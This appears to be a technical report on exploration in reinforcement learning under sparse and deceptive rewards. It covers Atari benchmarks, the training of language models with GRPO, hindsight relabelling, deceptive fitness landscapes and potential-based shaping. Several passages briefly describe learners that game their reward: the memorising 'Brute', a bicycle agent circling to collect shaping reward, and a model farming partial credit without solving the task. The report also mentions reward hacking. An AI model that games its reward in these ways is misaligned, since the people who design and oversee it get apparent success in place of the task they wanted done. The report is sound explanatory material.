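# Exploration under sparse and deceptive rewards

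## How a reinforcement learner explores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play Go and control robots, and since 2022 it has been a regular stage in training large language models.

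A reinforcement learner can earn rewards only for behaviour it has tried, so it needs to explore by trying new behaviour. Most systems explore by adding some randomness, which works well when rewards are frequent and point towards the goal. It works poorly when rewards are sparse, so that almost no early attempt earns one, or deceptive, so that small improvements lead away from the best solution.

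### The basic terms

A three-by-three grid is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A counter starts in the bottom-left corner and can move up, down, left or right; a move into the edge leaves it where it is. Reaching the top-right corner earns 1 point, and nothing else earns any. The game ends at that corner or after four moves, the fewest needed to reach it.

The *agent* is the program that chooses the moves, and its *environment* is the board. A *state* is the situation in which the agent has to choose, which here means the square the counter stands on and the number of moves left. An *action* is one move. After each action, the environment supplies a new state and a *reward*, which on this board is nearly always 0. An *episode* is one game from start to finish. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in an episode, and the *total reward*, often called the "return",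 is the sum of those rewards.

The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. For the grid, a table with four probabilities per state is enough. For anything larger, a neural network replaces the table, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters.

The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy. If the policy picks each of the four moves with equal probability, six of the 256 possible sequences of four moves (two ups and two rights, in any order) end in the rewarded corner, so the starting state has a value of 6/256, or about 0.023. Actions have values too. Opening with a move to the right raises the expected total to 3/64, or about 0.047. Opening with a move to the left lowers it to 0, because the counter bumps against the edge and has too few moves left to reach the corner. Many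 algorithms also discount rewards, counting them for less the later they come.

The agent starts without these values and has to estimate them from its own trajectories. Deep Q-Networks (DQN), a 2015 system that reached human level on a large share of Atari video games, relies entirely on such estimates. Its network takes the screen as input and predicts the value of each possible action.

### Where new behaviour comes from

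An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value might never discover that its estimates are wrong. The simplest fix is *epsilon-greedy* exploration, in which the agent picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. If ε is 0.1 and the agent has settled on one route to the corner of the grid, it follows that route exactly in about 73% of episodes.

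The other common source of variety is a stochastic policy, which gives each action a probability and samples from those probabilities. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) name epsilon-greedy and stochastic policies as the usual ways of mixing exploration into an episode. A random epsilon-greedy move is as likely to be a hopeless action as the second-best one, whereas sampling favours actions to which the policy already gives a fairly high probability. Some agents add noise to the network's parameters instead. One is Wayfarer, an Atari player that Lintunen and Machado (2026) built in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*.

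Training raises the probability of actions that have worked, so a policy that explores by sampling tries fewer alternatives as one action's probability nears 1. To counter this loss of variety, many algorithms add an *entropy bonus* to the quantity they maximise. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With four equally likely moves it is 1.39 (in natural-log units); it drops to 0.17 when one move takes 97% and the others 1% each, and to 0 when the choice is certain. The bonus is the entropy times a weight, which is hard to set. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, their survey of language-model training, that too small a weight fails to stop the loss of variety and too large a weight makes behaviour excessively random. The bonus also does not depend on where the actions lead, so a counter that moves randomly around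 the bottom-left corner can receive as much of it as one that crosses the board.

Exploring at random uses up attempts that the agent could have spent on what already works. This is the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Suppose the top-left corner of the grid gave a reward of 0.3 and ended the episode, and the agent found it first. The agent can now collect 0.3 on every attempt, or it can keep making random moves, which will reach the top-right corner about once in 51 attempts. The search forgoes at most about 15 points of reward on average, and each later attempt earns 0.7 more than before, so the agent makes up the loss after about 22 further attempts. The search is clearly worthwhile with a thousand attempts left, but not with ten. However, the agent cannot calculate this, because it has no information about the larger reward until it reaches it.

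### How a reward changes the policy

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. The agent plays an episode, and the algorithm then changes the network's parameters, θ, in proportion to

$$(R - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step *t*, and the gradient ∇ of its logarithm gives the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that probability fastest. *R* is the total reward of the episode, and the baseline *b* represents an ordinary result, often the average total reward over several episodes. The update makes every action in the episode more likely if *R* is above *b* and less likely if it is below. In a long episode, some of those actions will have been useless or harmful, and it takes many episodes for their effects to average out.

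Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the original grid and one of them reaches the corner. The baseline is 1/8, so the successful attempt gets a weight of 7/8, each failure gets −1/8, and the policy shifts towards the moves made in the successful attempt. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every total reward equals the baseline, so the weights are all zero and the policy doesn't change.

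Dropping the baseline would not help. Failed attempts earn zero reward, so they would still add nothing to the gradient. Successes would push up the probability of every action taken, but probabilities have to sum to 1, so when all attempts earn the same reward, those pushes cancel on average and leave only noise. A useful update needs attempts that differ in reward. Even on this tiny board, the uniformly random policy has about an 83% chance of failing eight attempts in a row.

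Value-based methods such as DQN have the same problem. They update each value estimate towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. If the agent has never received a reward, these updates contain no information about which action is better.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall

Much of the research on exploration uses two games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. Agents play them through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that provides dozens of Atari games for experiments. An episode is one game, and the total reward is the score. In the usual set-up, the agent sees the screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions once every four frames. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) describes this set-up for DQN.

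In Montezuma's Revenge the player guides an explorer through a pyramid of rooms, and the first points come from a key in the opening room. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps to reach it: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump from it to a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb one more ladder. Touching the enemy, a skull, is fatal, and so is walking off one of the platforms on the way. Lintunen and Machado put the whole route at about 70 decisions. None of the intermediate steps earns any points. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) breaks the route into seven instructions, and an agent that has followed all seven still has a score of zero until it touches the key.

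The player can then use the key to open one of two doors near the starting point, which uses up the key. The first level has 24 rooms and four keys. To finish it, the player must collect at least three keys, save two of them until the third-to-last room, and pass through at least 15 rooms.

In the 1982 game Pitfall, the player has twenty minutes to help Harry collect 32 treasures in a jungle of 255 screens. A magazine walkthrough, *It's a jungle out there!* (1982), takes the player to the right from the start. Harry jumps over holes and rolling logs, swings over a bog on a vine, crosses a lake on the heads of crocodiles while their mouths are shut, and jumps over a cobra. The first treasure, a gold bar worth 4,000 points, is on the seventh screen, behind a bog that opens and closes about every three seconds. The next treasure is on screen 28.

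In the Atari game *Pitfall*, a player who hits a log or falls down a hole loses points but not a life, so an agent moving at random meets penalties long before it finds treasure. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) reports that standard algorithms learn to stand still or move back and forth near the start.

The number of rooms visited is a fair measure of progress in Montezuma's Revenge, but less so in Pitfall, where most rooms hold no treasure. In the Pitfall experiments of *TopoExplore* (2026), finding additional rooms barely changed the score (6,956 points against 6,926).

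Ecoffet and colleagues use 4,753 as the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,463 on Pitfall. Methods that save promising game states and return to them have beaten both scores. As of October 2026, Lintunen and Machado knew of no agent, including their own, that had scored above zero on Pitfall while learning from one continuous stream of play.

Scores on these games mean little unless we know whether the test used *sticky actions*. The original console had no source of random numbers, so the same joystick moves from the same starting point always produced the same game. A program can exploit this by memorising a good sequence of moves without looking at the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the problem with a deliberately crude algorithm called the Brute, which stores the histories it has played, repeats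 the best one and occasionally varies it. On Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, nearly twice DQN's 3,501.

Their remedy was to make the controls slightly unreliable. At every frame, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. On the grid, the memorised sequence "up, up, right, right" would now fail a quarter of the time, because a repeated "up" at the third move wastes a step. A policy that checks which square it is on could recover if it had a move to spare. In Atari, where an agent usually holds each choice for four frames, the new action takes effect immediately three times in four. Otherwise it is usually a frame or two late, and it never takes effect in only about one in 256 decisions.

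This cut the Brute's Asterix score to 308, while DQN's fell only slightly, to 3,123. Simpler fixes, such as a random pause at the start of each game, leave everything after the start predictable, so the Brute still does well under them. Sticky actions have since become the standard test condition. The software framework *Dopamine* (2018) switches them on by default, and in its tests they usually lowered scores somewhat without changing which of two algorithms scored higher.

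### Language models in the same terms

The same vocabulary fits language models well, and Yang and colleagues set out the correspondence. For a mathematics problem, the state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or fragment of a word. The model is the policy. Each token simply extends the text, so all the randomness comes from the model's sampling. The episode ends when the model emits a token that marks the end of its answer or reaches a length limit. Every token before that earns 0, and a checker then gives a reward, for instance by comparing the final answer with the correct one or, for a programming task, by running tests on the code.

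A model that can search the web or run programs also writes its commands as tokens, but treating a whole tool call as one action is often more natural. The tool's output then becomes part of the text, so the next state depends on that output as well as on the model's choice.

A language model has far more options at each step than an agent playing Atari. Meta's Llama 3, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Learning is possible because the model has already learned from an enormous body of text, so its first attempts at a problem are often sensible and sometimes correct, whereas a network new to Montezuma's Revenge begins with more or less arbitrary moves. GRPO, one of the dominant training methods, samples a group of answers to the same problem and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, so a problem that the model always or never solves contributes nothing to the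 update.

Variety among the answers comes mainly from the sampling *temperature*, a setting that sharpens the token probabilities when low and flattens them when high. Some training runs also add an entropy bonus, though Yang and colleagues cite strong results both with and without one. Part of the difficulty is that a bonus spread equally over all tokens is inefficient, because tokens at which the model plans or changes direction tend to have higher entropy than those that carry out a step already decided on. Random choices between tokens can also produce a large group of solutions that differ in wording but follow the same strategy.

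## Why sparse rewards make exploration slow

Whether a reward is sparse depends on the policy as well as the task. The useful measure is *p*, the probability that one attempt earns any reward. On the three-by-three grid, *p* is about 2.3% for an agent that moves at random and 100% for one that knows the route. An agent whose policy stays the same needs 1/*p* attempts on average to earn its first reward, or about 43 for the random agent on the grid.

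Delayed rewards and noisy rewards also slow learning, but for other reasons. In Go, the result comes only after a couple of hundred moves, but every game a program plays against itself has a winner. It may be hard to work out which moves deserve the credit, but the program always has wins and losses to compare. A noisy reward, like the payout of a slot machine, varies even when the agent does the same thing. Averaging over more attempts reduces this noise, but it doesn't help an agent whose attempts have all earned zero.

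### The combination lock

An agent must open a lock that takes 20 steps. At each step it presses one of two buttons. The correct button moves it to the next step, and the other ends the attempt. The agent earns a reward only for opening the lock. If it presses at random, it succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average. Half of its attempts end at the first press, and only about one in a thousand gets through the first ten steps. Each extra step doubles the average number of attempts needed, so a 30-step lock would take about a billion.

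Epsilon-greedy exploration can be even worse. Suppose an agent makes a random move 10% of the time, and its initial estimates favour the wrong button at ten of the 20 steps. Its chance of opening the lock on each attempt is about one in 17 trillion until those estimates change.

Long reasoning tasks have the same structure. Yang and colleagues note that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) calculate how this affects training in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. Suppose a task has *n* parts, the model solves each with probability *q*, and only a complete solution earns a reward. The signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient then shrinks in proportion to $q^{n/2}$, so the number of attempts needed for an equally reliable update grows as $1/q^n$. A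 model that gets each part right 90% of the time completes a ten-part task on 35% of attempts, but a hundred-part task only about once in 38,000 attempts.

### Algorithms that keep count

A million attempts is the price of guessing at random. An agent that remembered which buttons had ended an attempt would open the 20-step lock within 21 attempts, because each failure rules out one of the 20 wrong buttons. (Saving the lock's state after each correct press and restarting from there would also work.)

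The well-known algorithms E3 (Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, 1998) and R-max (Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, 2002) turn this bookkeeping into a general method. Both count how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Once a count reaches a threshold, the algorithm treats the outcome of that action in that state as known and adds it to a model of the environment.

R-max then plans as if every unknown action led to the highest possible reward. This plan either earns close to the true maximum or has a good chance of taking the agent to an unknown action, which brings that action's count closer to the threshold. Because the number of states and actions is finite, the agent can try unknown actions only a limited number of times. E3 uses the same counts but chooses explicitly between a plan that collects reward and one that reaches an unknown state.

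Both algorithms guarantee that, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent does much worse than it could is at most a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the task. Doubling the lock from 20 steps to 40 raises the number of attempts random play needs from a million to a trillion, while an agent that keeps count needs at most 41 attempts instead of 21.

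However, a polynomial bound in the number of states is useful only when that number is manageable. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of memory, which could in principle hold 2¹⁰²⁴ different contents. A text of 100 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary has about 10⁵¹¹ possibilities. In such environments, an agent rarely meets exactly the same state twice. Nearly all its counts stay at zero or one, so almost every state remains unknown, and a rule to visit under-tried states gives little basis for choosing between them. A practical method has to treat similar states as the same, and the guarantee then depends on whether states that differ in important ways stay in separate groups.

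Keeping count also relies on signs of progress from the environment. If the lock showed only after the twentieth press whether the whole code was right, the agent would have to test codes one by one, and any algorithm would need at least about half a million attempts on average to open it.

### When every attempt in a batch fails

The share of groups that GRPO wastes because every attempt fails depends on *p* and the group size. If a group contains 16 attempts and *p* is 0.001, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, so the model can learn from only about one group in 63. At a *p* of 0.0001, it can learn from about one in 625. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problems just beyond a model's ability, where it has most to learn, are the most likely to produce groups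 in which every attempt fails.

Training can also make a rare success rarer. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on 9 million short text games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest four times in five. In a few games the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open it. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often the games showed a player switching tools after two failures, then trained the models by reinforcement learning with a reward for winning.

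When the switch appeared in one in 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. None of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in one in 232 or less often. In those 90 runs, the model's small initial probability of trying the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually works and kept earning rewards.

The best predictor of whether a run would learn the switch was the number of groups likely to contain at least one win with the hammer, which the researchers calculated before training. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch with about 10 such groups, a 50% chance with 35, and a 90% chance with 80. The total number of attempts predicted success less well. With the same 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded when each group had four attempts, but only 1 of 10 did when each had 256. Larger groups put more of the wins together, and a second win in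 the same group adds little.

With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none of the 90 had learned. The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. Still, the experiment is a good reason to consider the budget whenever a model appears unable to learn something.

### Binary and partial rewards compared

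A trainer can also reward partial success. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a strict binary reward on two deliberately simple tasks.

The first task was to produce the "box of chocolates" line from *Forrest Gump*. The binary reward was 1 for an output that contained the exact line, with a deduction for extra text, and 0 otherwise. The denser reward was 1 − *D*/*L*, where *D* is the smallest number of single-character edits that would turn the output into the line and *L* is the length of the longer of the two. An output with a few wrong letters therefore scored almost as well as a perfect one.

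The second task was a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It asks how many pairs of integers *x* and *y* between −100 and 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The answer is 117, and the binary reward was 1 for that number and 0 for anything else. For the denser reward, a second language model checked the solution for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Later milestones were worth more to give the model a reason to continue past the easy steps. The answer 118, which comes from counting *x* = *y* = 0 twice, received 0.6, and 117 received 1. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for reasoning in circles and 0.5 for not giving a properly formatted answer.

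They also fine-tuned some models to produce the right output more often and others to avoid it. The table gives success rates for the unmodified models and for one of the models trained to avoid the right output.

| Task | Model | Before training | After binary reward | After denser reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Quotation | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
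| Quotation | Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quotation | Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| AIME problem | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| AIME problem | The same model, trained to avoid the answer | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Clay and colleagues found that a denser reward helped models that already succeeded between 0.3% and 4% of the time, but every model that started at 0.00% stayed there. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model has almost no chance of producing. A success rate of 3.9% isn't very sparse, since nearly half of all groups of 16 would contain a success. The binary reward also failed on the AIME problem at 3.9% but worked on the quotation at 3.5%, so the initial success rate *p* can't be the whole explanation.

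The model trained to avoid the AIME answer did learn from the denser reward. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the value the formula gives for reaching all five milestones without the right answer. In general, reward shaping risks teaching a learner to collect the partial rewards without going on to solve the task.

Fu and colleagues had more success with harder problems. Their method takes a reference solution, lists its intermediate results and rewards each segment of the model's reasoning for reaching more of them. On long synthetic maths problems that the base model solved 5.6% of the time, training with a reward for the final answer raised the rate to 9.1%, and their method raised it to 19.1%. It also improved results on a set of problems that the base model had failed in all 16 trials. However, the method requires that a person or a stronger model already have a solution to each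 training problem.

### How pretraining changes the odds

Pretraining can greatly raise *p*. An agent that chooses the right button 95% of the time at each step opens the 20-step lock on 36% of its attempts, compared with one in a million before. This is why a plain binary reward is often enough to train a language model.

Pretraining can also lower *p*. If it gives the agent a habit of pressing the wrong button at one of the 20 steps, so that the agent presses the right one there only 0.1% of the time, its chance of opening the lock drops from 36% to about 0.04%. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, found such habits in atmospheric physics. Models often used a familiar formula on problems where it no longer applied, and their accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower than on matched problems where it did.

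### Does training go beyond the base model?

Training reinforces what the model samples, so researchers have argued about whether a trained model can ever produce solutions that the base model almost never would. The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* samples. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, it should raise pass@1 but not pass@256.

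Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. This held across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. They concluded that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve while making it more reliable on those it can still solve.

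Several later results are consistent with this. Cai and colleagues trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in the standard way, and average pass@256 fell by 0.5 percentage points. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, reports a gain of about two points on the first attempt and a loss of about three when the model had 64 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level maths problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The base model had solved all of them within 64 samples. Longer training did produce a genuine but modest improvement in reasoning.

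In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. Each method suits one of the two types of puzzle. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the version taught both methods learned which to use and got at least 95% right. The forwards-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only version at about 50%, and neither discovered the method it hadn't been taught.

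Ran and colleagues tested the limit most directly. Before training, they sampled their models repeatedly on problems covering 70 physical mechanisms. Across two models, the base model never solved a mechanism in 19 cases, and training fixed only three of them. The base model's pass@64 predicted very well which mechanisms training would fix. Supplying the first successes from outside the model helped in two studies. Ran and colleagues improved accuracy by 61 percentage points with a little supervised training on worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models by using a few teacher-written solutions in each round of training.

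Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the clearest evidence on the other side in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a model from scratch to apply simple rewriting rules, each of which replaces a short string with a single symbol, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce a long string to a given symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts that combined several rules into one step. The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 samples each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those levels with 16 samples. Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check every step and confirm that the shortcuts were valid.

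They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels that were too long for a step-by-step solution, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems with 16 samples. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 samples.

These results are compatible because a new skill has to succeed somewhere in training, but not on every problem where it will eventually be useful. In the rewriting experiment, 60% of the training problems were short enough for the model to solve one rule at a time, so it earned rewards from the start. It could practise on these and then apply what it learned to problems it had never solved. In one run of the hammer experiment, the model never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching tools there rose by 93 percentage points, because it had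 learned the general rule from other obstacles.

The skill also has to be close to what the model already knows. The model in the rewriting experiment had learned each rule in pretraining and lacked only the shortcuts. When its pretraining included few sequences of several reductions in a row, the shortcuts never reliably appeared. The models in the other experiments did not invent a missing formula or a method they had not been shown, except in the three cases in the physics study.

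Pass@*k* can overstate or understate what a base model can do. It can overstate ability because a correct answer may be a fluke. When Ran and colleagues reran the rare correct programs with new numbers, only about half still gave the right answer. It can understate ability because a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of 0.2%, which would produce about 200 successes in a training run that makes 100,000 attempts at similar problems. Most of these experiments also used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they don't show how far much larger training runs can go.

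On this evidence, standard training with a binary reward mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. It can also teach the model things it couldn't do before when easier problems exercise the same skill. Partial rewards or examples help when there are no such problems.

### Hindsight relabelling

Another response to sparse rewards is to learn from failed attempts by changing the goal afterwards. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with ice hockey. A player who shoots and misses the net to the right can still learn that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

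The method requires a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes a description of the goal state as input along with the current state. The agent attempts to reach a goal and stores the trajectory. It then stores a second copy in which it replaces the original goal with a state it reached, often the last one, and recalculates the rewards, so the attempt counts as a success. The learning algorithm must be able to learn from data generated by a policy other than the current one, as DQN can, because the agent chose those actions while pursuing a different goal.

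*Hindsight Experience Replay* demonstrated this on a row of *n* bits, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one bit at a time to match a target pattern and receives a reward of −1 at every step until it does. DQN alone could solve the task only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it solved the task with 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns. That is far too many to visit, but the agent succeeded because what it learns for one target carries over to others, since flipping a bit that differs from the target is always the right move.

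Without that kind of carry-over, relabelling can stall. The agent gets plenty of practice at reaching states it already reaches, but reaching the true goal depends on the neural network generalising from them. On the combination lock, most random attempts end within the first few steps. Relabelling would quickly teach the agent to get to step three, but knowing the first three buttons doesn't help it find the fourth. If told to reach step 20, the agent might go to step three and then guess, which would be useful, or it might press arbitrary buttons from the start. The method doesn't make it return to the furthest point it has reached and explore from there.

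Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, describe this as underexploration. In their simulated tasks, including mazes and block stacking, methods that depended on such generalisation failed where exploration was difficult. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found that the agent still struggled with sparse rewards when it had too little relabelled data, and that learning became less stable when it had too much.

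Andrychowicz and colleagues ran into the problem when they trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. At first they couldn't train any policy for this task, even with relabelling. An arm that moves at random hardly ever lifts the box, so almost all the relabelled goals would have been on the table. They solved this by starting half of the episodes with the box already in the gripper. Later they found they could start every episode normally if some of the goals were on the table and others in the air.

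## Why deceptive rewards mislead a learner

A reward is deceptive when the small changes that raise it lead away from the best solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart is the obvious way to free them, but it tightens the tube. The way out is to push them together first, which looks like a step backwards.

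The term "deceptive" comes from work on genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, often strings of bits, and produce new ones by mixing and mutating those with the best scores. In theory, these algorithms find short patterns of bits that tend to score well and combine them into longer ones. In 1987 David Goldberg called a problem deceptive if combining the best short patterns does not lead to the best string.

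In a three-bit example, the string 111 scores 10, 000 scores 8, any string with a single 1 scores 6, and any string with two 1s scores 0. Strings that start with 0 average 5, while those that start with 1 average 4. Strings that start with 00 average 7, compared with 5 for 11 and 3 for 01 or 10. The averages are the same at the other positions, so zeros score higher on average whether one or two bits are fixed, and the population drifts towards 000. From there, changing one bit lowers the score to 6 and changing two lowers it to 0.

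In a fully deceptive problem with one best string, the misleading string must be its exact opposite, as 000 is here. In *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*, Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993) constructed harder cases with two best strings. In their six-bit version, the best strings are 000000 and 111111, and all 20 strings with three 1s are misleading peaks. The number of misleading peaks grows exponentially with string length, but there are still only two best strings.

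Researchers have disagreed about how much deception matters. Lehman and Stanley cite some who thought the field overemphasised it and one who concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging. They loosely define a problem as deceptive if a reasonable algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. That would include the combination lock, where the reward gives the learner no direction. They also describe a deceptive objective as "actively pointing the wrong way", which is closer to how this report uses the term.

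More data helps when a reward is sparse, because enough attempts will eventually include a success, but when a reward is deceptive, more attempts can just give a more accurate estimate of an update in the wrong direction. Deception is different from reward hacking, in which a learner earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not want. In reward hacking, the reward's optimum is unwanted, so a better learner may only make things worse. A deceptive reward can lead a learner away from the optimum even when that optimum is what the designers wanted. "Deceptive" here means that the reward misleads the learner, not that an AI system deceives people.

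### The two-path example

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left ends the attempt with a reward of 1. Going right leads to four more two-way choices, with a reward of 10 if the agent makes all four correctly and 0 otherwise. The best policy goes right and receives 10 every time. But an agent that chooses at random makes all four later choices correctly in only one of 16 attempts on average, so its expected reward for going right is 10/16, or 0.625, which is less than the 1 it gets for going left. A policy-gradient update will therefore, on average, make the agent more likely to go left.

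Deception depends on the learner's current policy as well as on the task. With three later choices instead of four, going right would be worth 10/8, or 1.25, and the update would favour it. Even with four, the deception disappears if the agent makes each later choice correctly 57% of the time.

The learner has a chance to escape, because each success on the right-hand path also improves its later choices. Suppose it starts with a random policy, has a separate parameter for each choice and follows the exact gradient in small steps. Its probability of going right falls from 50% to about 48%, then rises because its later choices have become good enough. With seven later choices and the same assumptions, the probability falls to about 0.3% before it recovers, which is so low that the learner gets very little practice at the choices it needs to improve.

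The danger is greater for real agents because they estimate the gradient from a limited number of attempts. Even with four later choices, a batch of eight random attempts has a 78% chance of containing no reward of 10. Nearly every such batch pushes the agent towards going left, and an agent that takes large steps may abandon the right-hand path after a few of them.

### The deceptive maze

In Lehman and Stanley's best-known test of deception, a simulated robot has to find the exit of a maze. A neural network controls the robot, and an evolutionary algorithm improves the network by keeping and mutating the versions that score best. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) describes a robot with six rangefinders that detect the walls and four other sensors that give the general direction of the exit. The network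 turns these readings into a speed and a rate of turning. The robot cannot see the whole maze, so the algorithm has to find a way of reacting to nearby walls that leads the robot to the exit.

An obvious score is how close the robot gets to the exit, but the medium and hard versions of the maze have dead ends that are near the exit and separated from it by a wall. A robot that drives into one gets a good score. The true route first leads away from the exit, so a robot that gets only part of the way along it scores worse, and the algorithm discards it. The population often converges on robots that drive into a dead end.

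Measuring the distance along the corridors or rewarding the robot for passing chosen waypoints would remove the deception, but only someone who knew the route could do either. Woolley and Stanley point out that in most problems of interest, nobody knows the intermediate steps in advance. Novelty search, which ignores the distance to the exit, did much better in this maze, and letting people pick out promising robots did better still.

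*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) instead proposes splitting the objective into parts. It uses lexicase selection, which chooses candidates by comparing them on one part at a time, in random order. A candidate that excels at one part can then survive even if its overall score is poor. This solved deceptive problems without a separate mechanism for maintaining variety. Lehman and Stanley had earlier cautioned that adding objectives can make a problem harder as well as easier, and that deception can still mislead a search with several objectives.

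### How shaping can mislead

Shaping adds intermediate rewards to make a sparse reward denser, but it can also make the reward deceptive. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant target. An untrained agent would hardly ever reach the target by chance, so they rewarded it for riding towards the target. At first they did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles because it could collect the reward on every lap without being penalised for turning back.

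Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a different version of the story, in which the agent also gets a reward for balancing. It circles because turning towards the target risks a fall. The slides also describe a robot footballer that gets a small reward for reaching the ball. These rewards can add up to more than the reward for scoring a goal.

If circling earns more in total than reaching the target, shaping has changed the optimum, and even a perfect learner would circle. The reward is deceptive when reaching the target still earns more but circling is easier to discover. A designer can rule out a changed optimum mathematically, but deception is much harder to rule out.

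### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. For the bicycle, this could be minus the distance to the target. Moving from state *s* to state *s′* then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

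Here γ is the discount factor, the number by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is the change in potential. An agent that cycles 10 metres closer to the target earns 10 and loses 10 on the way back, so riding in a full circle earns no extra reward overall.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode of *T* steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

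Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left. That depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. Shaping therefore changes the expected total reward of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. (In a task that never ends, the term with γ^*T* shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.)

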